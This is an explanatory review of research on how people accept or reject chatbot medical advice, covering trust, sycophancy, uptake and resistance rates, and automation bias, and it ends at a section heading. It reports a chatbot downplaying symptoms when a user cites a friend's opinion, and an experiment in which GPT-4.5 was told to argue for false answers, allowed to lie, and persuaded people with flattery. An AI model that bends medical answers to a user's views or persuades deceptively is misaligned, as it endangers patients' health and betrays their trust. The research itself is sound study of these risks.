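# When users accept or reject a chatbot's answer: sycophancy, over-trust and confidence in medical conversations

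## What it means to accept or reject a model's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce a fitting reply. People increasingly ask chatbots medical questions, and many already have a view of their own. When the model's answer differs from that view, the person has to either keep their view or accept the answer. Researchers disagree about what most often goes wrong in that choice.

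Suppose a 52-year-old woman notices, two days after a long flight, that her left calf is painful and swollen. She tells a chatbot that she went for a hard run when she got home and thinks she has pulled a muscle, and asks how long to rest the leg. The chatbot replies that swelling in one calf after a flight can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, and that a doctor should look at it today. She answers that she has pulled this muscle before and it felt exactly like this. The chatbot repeats its advice, and she has to decide whether to call the doctor or just rest the leg.

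More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gave a figure of roughly 200 million, or one in four of more than 800 million regular users, though that count covered "healthcare" and may have been narrower. Independent surveys have measured use in the United States. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 34% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June use chatbots for at least one of eight listed health purposes. A quarter of all those surveyed use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the 34%, nearly half find the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it of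 little or no help. The health research organization KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

People often use a chatbot alongside other sources of advice. In a survey from late 2025, West Health (2026) found that more than half of recent users look things up with AI before or after seeing a doctor. None of these surveys checked whether the answers were right or what people did with them, so evidence on both has to come from experiments.

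### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the model's answer, and the user's final choice shows it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and notes that people may take advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. The woman with the sore calf might distrust chatbots and still ring the doctor, because the call takes ten minutes and a clot can kill. Or she might have found the model right many times before and still stay at home, because this time she feels sure.

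Trusting a model's advice and accepting it were only weakly related in a study that used the best questionnaire made for this setting. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, had a language model draft 60 statements, then used automated checks and expert ratings to cut these to ten, five about trust and five about distrust, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." They gave each of 385 people in the UK a written case and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or look after the problem themselves. The participants then read advice from an OpenAI model, chose again and filled in the scale. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, the trust score correlated with switching to the model's answer at r = 0.35, so trust accounts for about an eighth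 of the variation in who switched. For an older, general questionnaire about trust in automated systems, the correlation was 0.24. The true link may be weaker still, since people rated their trust after deciding whether to switch.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a comparable result, a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less.

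A survey finding that people trust chatbots is weak evidence about what they do with the advice, and weaker evidence about whether they use it well. Kopka and colleagues counted any switch as reliance, whether the advice was good or bad. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point about trust for the whole field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, noting that a user can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

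### Evidence and pressure

Deference means giving up one's own answer for the other party's, and either the user or the model can defer. Sometimes deferring is right. If the woman adds that a doctor scanned the leg yesterday and found no clot, the model should change its advice. If she only insists more firmly that it is a pulled muscle, a clot is just as likely as before. Both replies are pushback, a user's objection to the model's answer, but only the one about the scan includes new evidence.

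Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. It is hard to measure in a single conversation because a patient's opinion about her own body is itself some evidence. If she says her last strain felt the same, a careful adviser should perhaps shift a little toward her view, but there is no sharp line past which the shift becomes sycophantic.

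Experimenters get around this problem by holding the symptoms fixed and changing only the opinion. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* describes an early 2026 test of this kind on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot. Researchers wrote 60 medical scenarios with 16 variations each. When the patient mentioned that a friend thought it was nothing serious, the chatbot was almost 12 times more likely to play the symptoms down. A friend's guess gives a doctor almost no information, so the chatbot seems to have changed its answer without evidence. However, the ratio could be this large because the chatbot rarely played symptoms down without the friend's comment. OpenAI also objected that the study judged single replies, whereas the chatbot is designed for users to ask follow-up questions and give more context.

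A milder, related behavior is social sycophancy, in which a model validates or flatters the user without necessarily changing a factual judgment. For example, a model might praise the woman for knowing her body so well but keep its advice that she see a doctor today.

She, too, may ring the doctor because the model drew her attention to the flight, which she had not thought relevant, or because it repeated itself in a confident tone until she gave in. An experiment that records only the final choice will count both as reliance.

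### Four cases

Whether reliance is good depends on who was right. In this research, an answer is right if it matches a reference that the experimenters fixed in advance. For the sore calf, a sensible reference is what a competent doctor would advise given the same facts. By that standard, the advice to have the leg examined is right even if the calf turns out to be only strained. The user and the model can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The table lists them with invented numbers for 100 questions.

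| User's first answer | Model's answer | Questions | If the user keeps the first answer | If the user takes the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | Right | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Right (resists wrong advice) | Wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Wrong (under-reliance) | Right (takes up correct advice) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong | Wrong |

Alone, this user gets 50 questions right and the model gets 80. Now let the user accept a share *a* of the model's answers whenever the two disagree, with no ability to tell good ones from bad. The 40 questions on which both are right stay right. Of the 10 that only the user had right, the user keeps 10(1 − *a*), and of the 40 that only the model had right, the user gains 40*a*. The score is

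40 + 10(1 − *a*) + 40*a* = 50 + 30*a*.

Out of 100 questions, a user who never accepts the model's answer gets 50 right, and a user who always accepts it gets 80 right. A user who chose perfectly between the two answers would get 90 right, missing only the 10 questions that neither the user nor the model had answered correctly.

Blind acceptance helps here only because the model is right more often than the person when the two disagree. If the 10 and the 40 were swapped, the score would be 80 − 30*a*, and each extra acceptance would lower it on average. So a rise in accuracy after people start using a model doesn't prove that they judge its answers well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real example, in which participants accepted more of an AI's advice when it came with explanations but showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The explanations raised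 the share of appropriate choices by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

The same calculation can account for sycophancy. Suppose the model drops its answer in a share *s* of the disagreements, again regardless of who is right. In a disagreement, the model's original answer then becomes the final answer only if the model keeps it and the user accepts it, so the score becomes 50 + 30*a*(1 − *s*). A user who accepts everything from a model that gives way half the time scores 65, and so does a user who accepts half of what a model that never gives way offers. Someone who looks only at final answers can't tell these cases apart, even though raising the score requires changing the model in the first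 case and the user's behavior in the second.

### Two rates

To find out whether people discriminate, one needs a separate figure for each of the two cases in which only one party is right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed such a pair in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions:

- **Uptake of correct advice** = cases where the user began wrong, the model was right and the user finished right ÷ all cases where the user began wrong and the model was right.
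- **Resistance to wrong advice** = cases where the user began right, the model was wrong and the user finished right ÷ all cases where the user began right and the model was wrong.

Researchers call them relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in ten of their 22 studies and RSR in nine. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports both for dermatologists.

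In the worked example, the score is 40 + 40 × uptake + 10 × resistance. A user who accepts blindly has an uptake of *a* and a resistance of 1 − *a*, which add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 is a sign of judgment. A user with an uptake of 70% and a resistance of 60% accepts 32 of the 50 disputed answers and scores 74, about five points more than the 69 or so they would score by accepting blindly at the same rate. Always accepting, however, would score 80. Even a user who catches every one of this model's errors needs an uptake above 75% to beat that score.

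That last comparison gives every error the same weight, but in medicine some errors do much more harm than others. Missing a blood clot is far worse than wasting an afternoon in a waiting room, so a user who rejects the few dangerous wrong answers may do better than we would expect from the score.

Reporting only uptake or only resistance can mislead badly. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised uptake by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed the features behind the AI's advice, but lowered resistance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, but reporting only the uptake result would have made the explanations with examples look like a success.

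Both rates leave out questions on which the user and model agreed from the start. The user in the example who never accepts anything still ends up with the model's answer on at least 40 questions, and simply counting agreements would wrongly include these as reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures only cases of initial disagreement. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) stopped showing advice that matched the participant's first answer, after a trial in which none of the ten students changed their mind on seeing matching advice.

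Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review don't follow this practice. They use an older scheme that also counts a case as over-reliance when a user starts wrong, sees wrong advice and stays wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the user who ignores the model completely would have ten cases of over-reliance under that scheme. Over-reliance figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

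Calculating both rates requires a record of the participant's first answer, so in most experiments the participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review do this. Real users seldom state an answer before they ask, and having to state one may make participants less willing to change it than they would be at home.

### When the answer is a number

Research on advice between people had an older measure, for answers that lie on a scale:

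weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a man puts his ten-year risk of a heart attack at 10%, the model estimates 30%, and he settles on 20%, the weight he gave the advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he adopted it fully. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) calls this weight a common metric in the psychology of advice. It suits risks, doses and days of recovery, where a person can move part of the way toward the advice. For a choice between separate options, such as clot or strain, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice.

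The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, and it gives extreme values when the gap between them is small. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes rounds with gaps below five units and limits the remaining values to between 0 and 1. The result still depends on how the data are combined. Averaged over participants, the weight was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled estimate from the same kind of rounds, in which large gaps count for more, gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which put the company's AI first instead of last. Neither figure measures the quality of the advice.

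### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is how sure a person or model is of an answer. People rate their own confidence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, asked participants to do so on a seven-point scale before and after the AI's advice. To measure a model's confidence, researchers often ask it the same question repeatedly and count how many times it gives each answer. If it answers "clot" eight times out of ten, its confidence in that answer is 80%.

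Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure on each of 50 questions should get 40 of them right, and someone who gets only 30 is overconfident. But good calibration is not enough for a user to judge when to listen to the model. The user in the worked example starts with the right answer to 50 of 100 questions. If that user rated every answer at 50%, the ratings would be perfectly calibrated but would not help with that judgment. To help, confidence has to be higher on the questions where the user is right.

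In KFF's poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. The figure was 69% among those who use AI for health at least monthly and 51% among those who do so rarely or never. KFF did not test whether they could, so the poll does not show whether their confidence was justified.

### Four views of what goes wrong

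Some researchers hold that users accept too much, because they rarely resist wrong advice and fluent answers mislead them. Others think users now lose more by rejecting correct answers, since the model is often more accurate than they are. Others trace the problem to the model, which drops or softens a correct answer once the user has expressed an opinion. Still others hold that users' own confidence is a good enough guide, since people tend to keep their view when they are sure and right, and to take advice when they are unsure and the model is more likely to be right.

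## The view that users accept too much

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers who think that users accept too much argue that people without medical training judge an answer largely by its wording, so wrong answers persuade them about as well as right ones. They add that users seldom find out which answers were wrong. Suppose a chatbot had told the woman with the sore calf that it was only a strain, and she had rested and recovered. She would probably think the chatbot was right, even if the pain had come from a small clot that dissolved by itself. And if a chatbot had sent her to a doctor who found no clot, she might decide that it had worried her for nothing, although the advice was right. If people so rarely learn from experience which advice was good, they have little reason to become more careful.

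### Telling wrong answers from right ones

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 members of the public to judge answers to medical questions. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, but the AI answers came from a version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-2) older than ChatGPT. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and generated an AI answer to each. Four doctors marked every AI answer as accurate, perhaps accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these marks to put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. Each participant saw ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones.

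In the first of three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed right about half the time, as they would have by tossing a coin, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
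|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on the first three ratings, and the inaccurate ones scored about the same as the doctors'. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, the researchers showed participants a randomly assigned label naming the source. The label "Doctor" raised trust in accurate AI answers but made no clear difference to trust in inaccurate ones.

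The 87% may be less alarming than it looks, because the low-accuracy group could include answers that no doctor had called wrong. An answer fell into that group even if three doctors marked it "Maybe" and the fourth marked it "Yes." The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Three of the four later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and they rated the AI answers well below those. Six other doctors, who rated both kinds without knowing the source, found no significant difference. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been about as good as the HealthTap doctors' answers, in which case participants who liked them equally well were not making a mistake.

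The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually volunteer on such forums and may not have given their best answers. In one exchange that Shekar and colleagues reprint, a football player asks how to tape his fingers and receives a long, misspelled paragraph from the doctor and five tidy sentences from GPT-3.

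Participants in these experiments imagined being the patient and said what they would do. They didn't talk with the model or give an answer of their own first. The study therefore measures trust and intention, and we can't calculate uptake or resistance from it.

People did much better at spotting bad advice in a more recent survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Three exchanges dealt with each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. Ten of the replies were accurate and five were not. Eight were worded confidently and seven tentatively. Seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the advice doesn't replace a doctor's.

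Inaccurate advice lowered trust by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.1). Age, gender, health literacy and earlier use of chatbots made no significant difference. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Acceptance varied widely between errors. Only 11% accepted the claim that heartburn "is never dangerous," whereas 36% accepted that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration," and another 23% were neutral. The second claim sounds reasonable, and it could keep someone with a serious condition at home.

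The survey gives less support to the idea that a confident tone is what misleads people. The table shows averages calculated from the published ratings, on the same seven-point scale.

| Wording and accuracy | "The chatbot sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, accurate | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Tentative, accurate | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Confident, inaccurate | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Tentative, inaccurate | 4.1 | 3.7 |

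How confident the chatbot sounded to participants depended on whether its advice was accurate and hardly at all on its wording. Participants were more willing to follow wrong advice when it was worded tentatively, but the tentative wrong answers were about chest pain and headache and the confident ones were about rash, heartburn and fever, so the wording may not have caused the difference. Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. With a disclaimer, the share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% depending on the scenario, and the range without one was about as wide.

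Denecke and Gabarron rightly call their findings exploratory. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of any of them. Every participant saw the scenarios in the same order and may have grown warier along the way. No clinician checked which replies were accurate. Still, a gap between 75% and 23% is hard to reconcile with the idea that lay people can't tell good medical advice from bad at all.

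### Learning from the advisor's record

In both of these studies, people rated finished answers. In a conversation, a user can ask questions and raise objections, which might expose a wrong answer but also gives the model more chances to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments and also looked at whether people become warier of an advisor that keeps getting things wrong.

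Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. In one question, someone in a canoe on a swimming pool puts a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the pool's water level goes up or down. It goes down, but only 19% of students got this right in a preliminary test. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

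In Experiment 1, the first four conversations established the advisor's track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed advisor twice and an unhelpful advisor never. The 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth and final question, the advisor always disagreed with the student, who had begun with the right answer in about half the cases. Students adopted the advisor's answer in 95% of cases after a helpful record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% after an unhelpful one.

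The students learned from an advisor's record, but most still followed one they had just seen get all four questions wrong. They rated this advisor's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their trust would suggest.

The 61% is less damning than it sounds, because the final question was one each student had felt especially unsure about, with confidence averaging just 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that a person with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, would switch answers by chance in (1 − *c*)/2 of cases. With *c* = 0.21, students who ignored the advisor and guessed again would have appeared to follow it about 40% of the time. Students followed the unhelpful advisor significantly more often than that, though not by a huge margin.

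Because the advisor disagreed with every student on the final question, we can also express the figures as uptake and resistance. Across the three records, students who began wrong switched to the right answer 76% of the time (uptake), and students who began right kept their answer 18% of the time (resistance). These rates add up to 94%, slightly below the 100% we would expect from someone who accepts advice blindly, but chance could easily explain the shortfall. Accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

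In Experiment 2, 128 students went through the same procedure but were never told the correct answers. The advisor's record then made no difference. Students adopted its final answer in 90% of cases after a helpful record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after an unhelpful one.

This happened even though students had resisted many of the false claims. In the first four conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, the unhelpful advisor persuaded them in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the helpful one. Yet they had not become more skeptical of the unhelpful advisor by the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

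Experiment 3 addressed the objection that people had given up only answers they hardly believed. The final question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. By the formula above, fewer than 3% would switch by chance. The researchers also randomly assigned the 420 students to learn the correct answers or not, whereas the first two experiments had compared separate groups recruited at different times. For some students, they replaced the conversation with a hint, a single message stating that "the correct answer is" a given option, without reasons. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

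| Form of advice | Advisor right on the first four | Advisor wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students learned the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

When students did not learn the correct answers, an advisor that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time. Four errors in a row did not make students detectably less likely to be persuaded, even on a question where they were right and almost certain. The 10-point gap could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that being wrong makes an advisor more persuasive.

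The 67% in the first row may matter more for medicine. These students had seen the advisor be right four times, and two-thirds of them then followed its wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback on its record. Feedback helps people who have a bad advisor, but it makes people with a good one more likely to follow its occasional mistakes. A chatbot that is usually right about health will make mistakes of this kind.

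### Hints, people and flattery

In Experiment 3, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while hints persuaded 17%. This is some of the best evidence that the model's prose persuades people, rather than the mere fact that an AI has given an answer. But it doesn't separate the effect of fluency from that of substance, because a conversation also supplies reasons and replies to objections. A person who changes their mind on hearing a reason is behaving sensibly, even if the reason later turns out to be false.

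In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers recruited American adults online instead of students, gave every advisor a helpful or a mixed record, and told everyone receiving advice the correct answers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the answer the model argued for in 83% of cases, compared with 65% for human advisors. When the advisor disagreed in the first conversation, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and the human 50%. A helpful record increased only the model's influence. On the final question, people adopted the model's answer in 90% of cases after a helpful record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors.

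Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and can only fall. They had expected people to be wary at first and to defer more as the model kept giving correct advice, but its success rate rose only from 83% to 90% over a run of correct advice, which was not a significant change.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the people. They had no special knowledge of the questions, wrote messages about a quarter as long as the model's, and had to argue against their own initial answer about half the time. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, compared with 5% for the model. A doctor explaining why a swollen calf needs a scan would presumably do better than they did.

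Jones and colleagues also had another model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the AI advisor's first message flattered the user, the odds of the user agreeing in the end were about 2.5 times higher, after adjusting for how the user had opened the conversation. Here flattery went along with people changing their minds, whereas the usual worry about social sycophancy is that it makes people feel good about what they already believe. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the advisor may have flattered users who already seemed likely to agree.

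Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more often right at first but no harder to persuade. Those who more enjoyed effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire in the first three experiments, were slightly harder to persuade.

### When the truth helps

High acceptance would be less of a worry if right answers were much more persuasive than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues looked for such a truth advantage. They found none in the final questions of Experiments 1 and 2, but people had little idea of the answers to those questions. For a clearer picture, they pooled 677 disagreements with an AI advisor in which the truth of its answer did not depend on its record. People sided with the advisor in 81% of these disagreements when it argued for a true answer and 71% when it argued for a false one.

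Nearly all of the difference came from people who were confident at the start. The next table gives the share of people the model persuaded, estimated from the pooled data.

| User's initial confidence | User wrong, model argues for the truth | User right, model argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

At 50% confidence, people accepted right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate. At 90%, uptake was 77% and resistance 40%, so people discriminated somewhat between right and wrong advice, but most still gave up a correct answer when the model's advice was wrong. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with a confidence of 90% or more, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a symptom often do so because they don't know what it is, which puts them closer to the top row of the table.

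The advantage appeared only in conversation. Among students in Experiment 3 who received hints and never learned the correct answers, 25% accepted true hints and 32% accepted false ones over the first four questions. Arguing seems to expose the weaknesses of a false position, at least to people who know enough to notice them. In Experiment 4, the human advisors won 65% of final disagreements when arguing for the truth and 33% when not. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. A skilled persuader may be able to make up for a bad case, although GPT-5's gap was not reliably different from the human advisors' gap.

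Part of the advantage may also have come from the AI advisors abandoning their assigned position. They did so in 8% of conversations when they defended a falsehood, but in only one of 1,467 when they defended the truth. When the researchers excluded these conversations from the pooled data, the overall advantage shrank to just below the threshold for significance. If anything, the link with confidence became stronger.

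### What the experiments leave out

GPT-4.5 was told that its "only goal" was to get the participant to choose its answer, and that it did not matter whether the answer was correct. An ordinary chatbot that is wrong about a sore calf has no such instructions, and it may hedge, mention other possibilities or correct itself when the user asks a good question. None of the four experiments included a model answering as it normally would, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. The everyday rate could be lower or higher. Jones and colleagues note that an advisor might be more persuasive when its errors are honest mistakes.

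Following the advisor was also reasonable. The model could have answered the questions correctly without the researchers' intervention. A person who is 21% sure about a physics puzzle, and who knows that such models usually get these right, has good reason to defer. Deferring failed in the experiment because the researchers had arranged for the advisor to be wrong far more often than it normally would be. The results do show that people in this position got very little warning from the conversation itself.

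The students were also not in pain and had no money at stake. A patient knows more about her own body than the students knew about canoes, and she would lose more by being wrong. Denecke and Gabarron's participants, who did face medical questions, rejected most of the bad advice. However, some of that advice was crude, and they saw only one reply at a time. In a real conversation, a user who doubted that her headache came from eye strain could say so, and the chatbot would have another chance to convince her.

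### Doctors

Medical training ought to make wrong advice easier to resist. The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

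Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

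Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so its design can't support the paper's claim that automation bias caused the whole drop. Suppose a doctor would miss a diagnosis alone, gets it right with good advice and misses it with bad advice. The bad advice has left this doctor no worse off than having no AI, yet the case adds to the difference between the groups. Doctors misled by the errors surely account for some of the 14-point drop, but the trial doesn't show how much.

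A rough calculation also suggests that the doctors found the right diagnosis in most of the cases where the recommendation was wrong, rather than simply accepting it. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have averaged about 62% on the three with errors to reach 76.1% overall. However, some of the doctors had never looked at the recommendation.

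Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. This experiment also had nobody working without suggestions, but trained readers are unlikely to have got four out of five wrong by themselves unless the 12 mammograms were unusually difficult.

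The supposed AI gave a rating with no explanation, so fluent prose can't have persuaded the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. A good record may be enough to persuade people, which would fit the 67% in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

There is less evidence from actual clinics, and it points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, compared the notes of specialists who had received assessments from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who had worked without it. A statistical classifier could not tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment. The specialists evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments.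 But the notes would also look alike if the specialists had hardly used the assessments, and the comparison doesn't single out cases in which the assessment was wrong.

### How much acceptance is too much

In the earlier example, the user alone gets 50 questions out of 100 right and the model gets 80. With the uptake of 76% and resistance of 18% from Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the score is

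40 + 40 × 0.76 + 10 × 0.18 = 72.2.

These are the habits of someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and they still add 22 points. Now swap the two parties, so that the user alone gets 80 right and the model 50. The same habits give

40 + 10 × 0.76 + 40 × 0.18 = 54.8,

which is 25 points worse than if the user had never asked. With a model that is usually right, then, accepting a lot is a good policy on average, and users in some other experiments lose points by turning down correct advice.

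The objections therefore narrow this view's original claim. Lay people can often recognize bad medical advice when the error is crude. When an error is plausible and they are unsure of their own answer, they accept it about as readily as a correct answer. Repeated errors of this kind do not make them more cautious unless someone tells them the right answers. The average score also obscures the potential harm. In the first calculation, the user gives up about eight of the ten answers that only they had right, and even one of those could have correctly identified a blood clot.

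## The view that users reject too much good advice

Other researchers worry more about correct answers that users reject. They argue that people give too much weight to their own first answer, so they benefit less than they could from a good advisor. If they are right, most users would do better to accept more advice, even though they would also accept a few more mistakes. The woman with the sore calf would be a typical case if she stayed at home because she relied on her memory of her last muscle strain.

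### Why people discount advice

This view grew out of judge-advisor experiments, which are much older than chatbots. In these experiments, one person (the judge) receives another's estimate. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that judges gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and called this egocentric discounting. It also found that advisors may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

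Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much people discount advice. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate for each event and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average, they moved 27% of the way toward the advice. The advisors were about as accurate as the students they advised, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that moving 44% of the way would have been best.

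A little algebra shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose that neither person's estimates lean in one direction and that their errors are independent, with variance *J* for the judge and *A* for the advisor. The weight on advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is

*w* = *J* / (*J* + *A*).

If the judge and advisor are equally accurate, *w* is 0.5. If the advisor's errors are typically half the size of the judge's, *J* is four times *A* and *w* is 0.8. If the advisor's errors are twice the size, *w* is 0.2. Whether a weight is too low therefore depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the judge. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on these experiments, points out that even judges who weight an expert's advice equally with their own opinion are discounting it.

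Yaniv's students lost surprisingly little accuracy by discounting advice. If the student and the adviser are equally accurate, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 leaves 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61 of the original squared error, compared with 0.50 for the best weight, so a typical error shrinks by about 22% instead of 29%. The students' average error fell by 20%, from 56 years to 45, and Yaniv estimated that giving advice more weight would have reduced it by only another 3% to 6%. People who move a quarter of the way toward a second opinion get most of its benefit. But many medical decisions are yes-or-no. The woman either has her leg examined or she doesn't, and if she stays at home, having given the advice some weight doesn't help her.

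Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's, so their own seems better supported. This fits the finding that the more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice less weight (0.20) than the less knowledgeable half did (0.33). Vanity is a less likely explanation, since the students answered privately and earned more for being accurate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer made up the advice by adding years to the student's estimate or subtracting them. Students gave the advice more weight when it happened to point toward the truth. If Yaniv is right, people should discount advice less when the advisor gives reasons, as a chatbot usually does.

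### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

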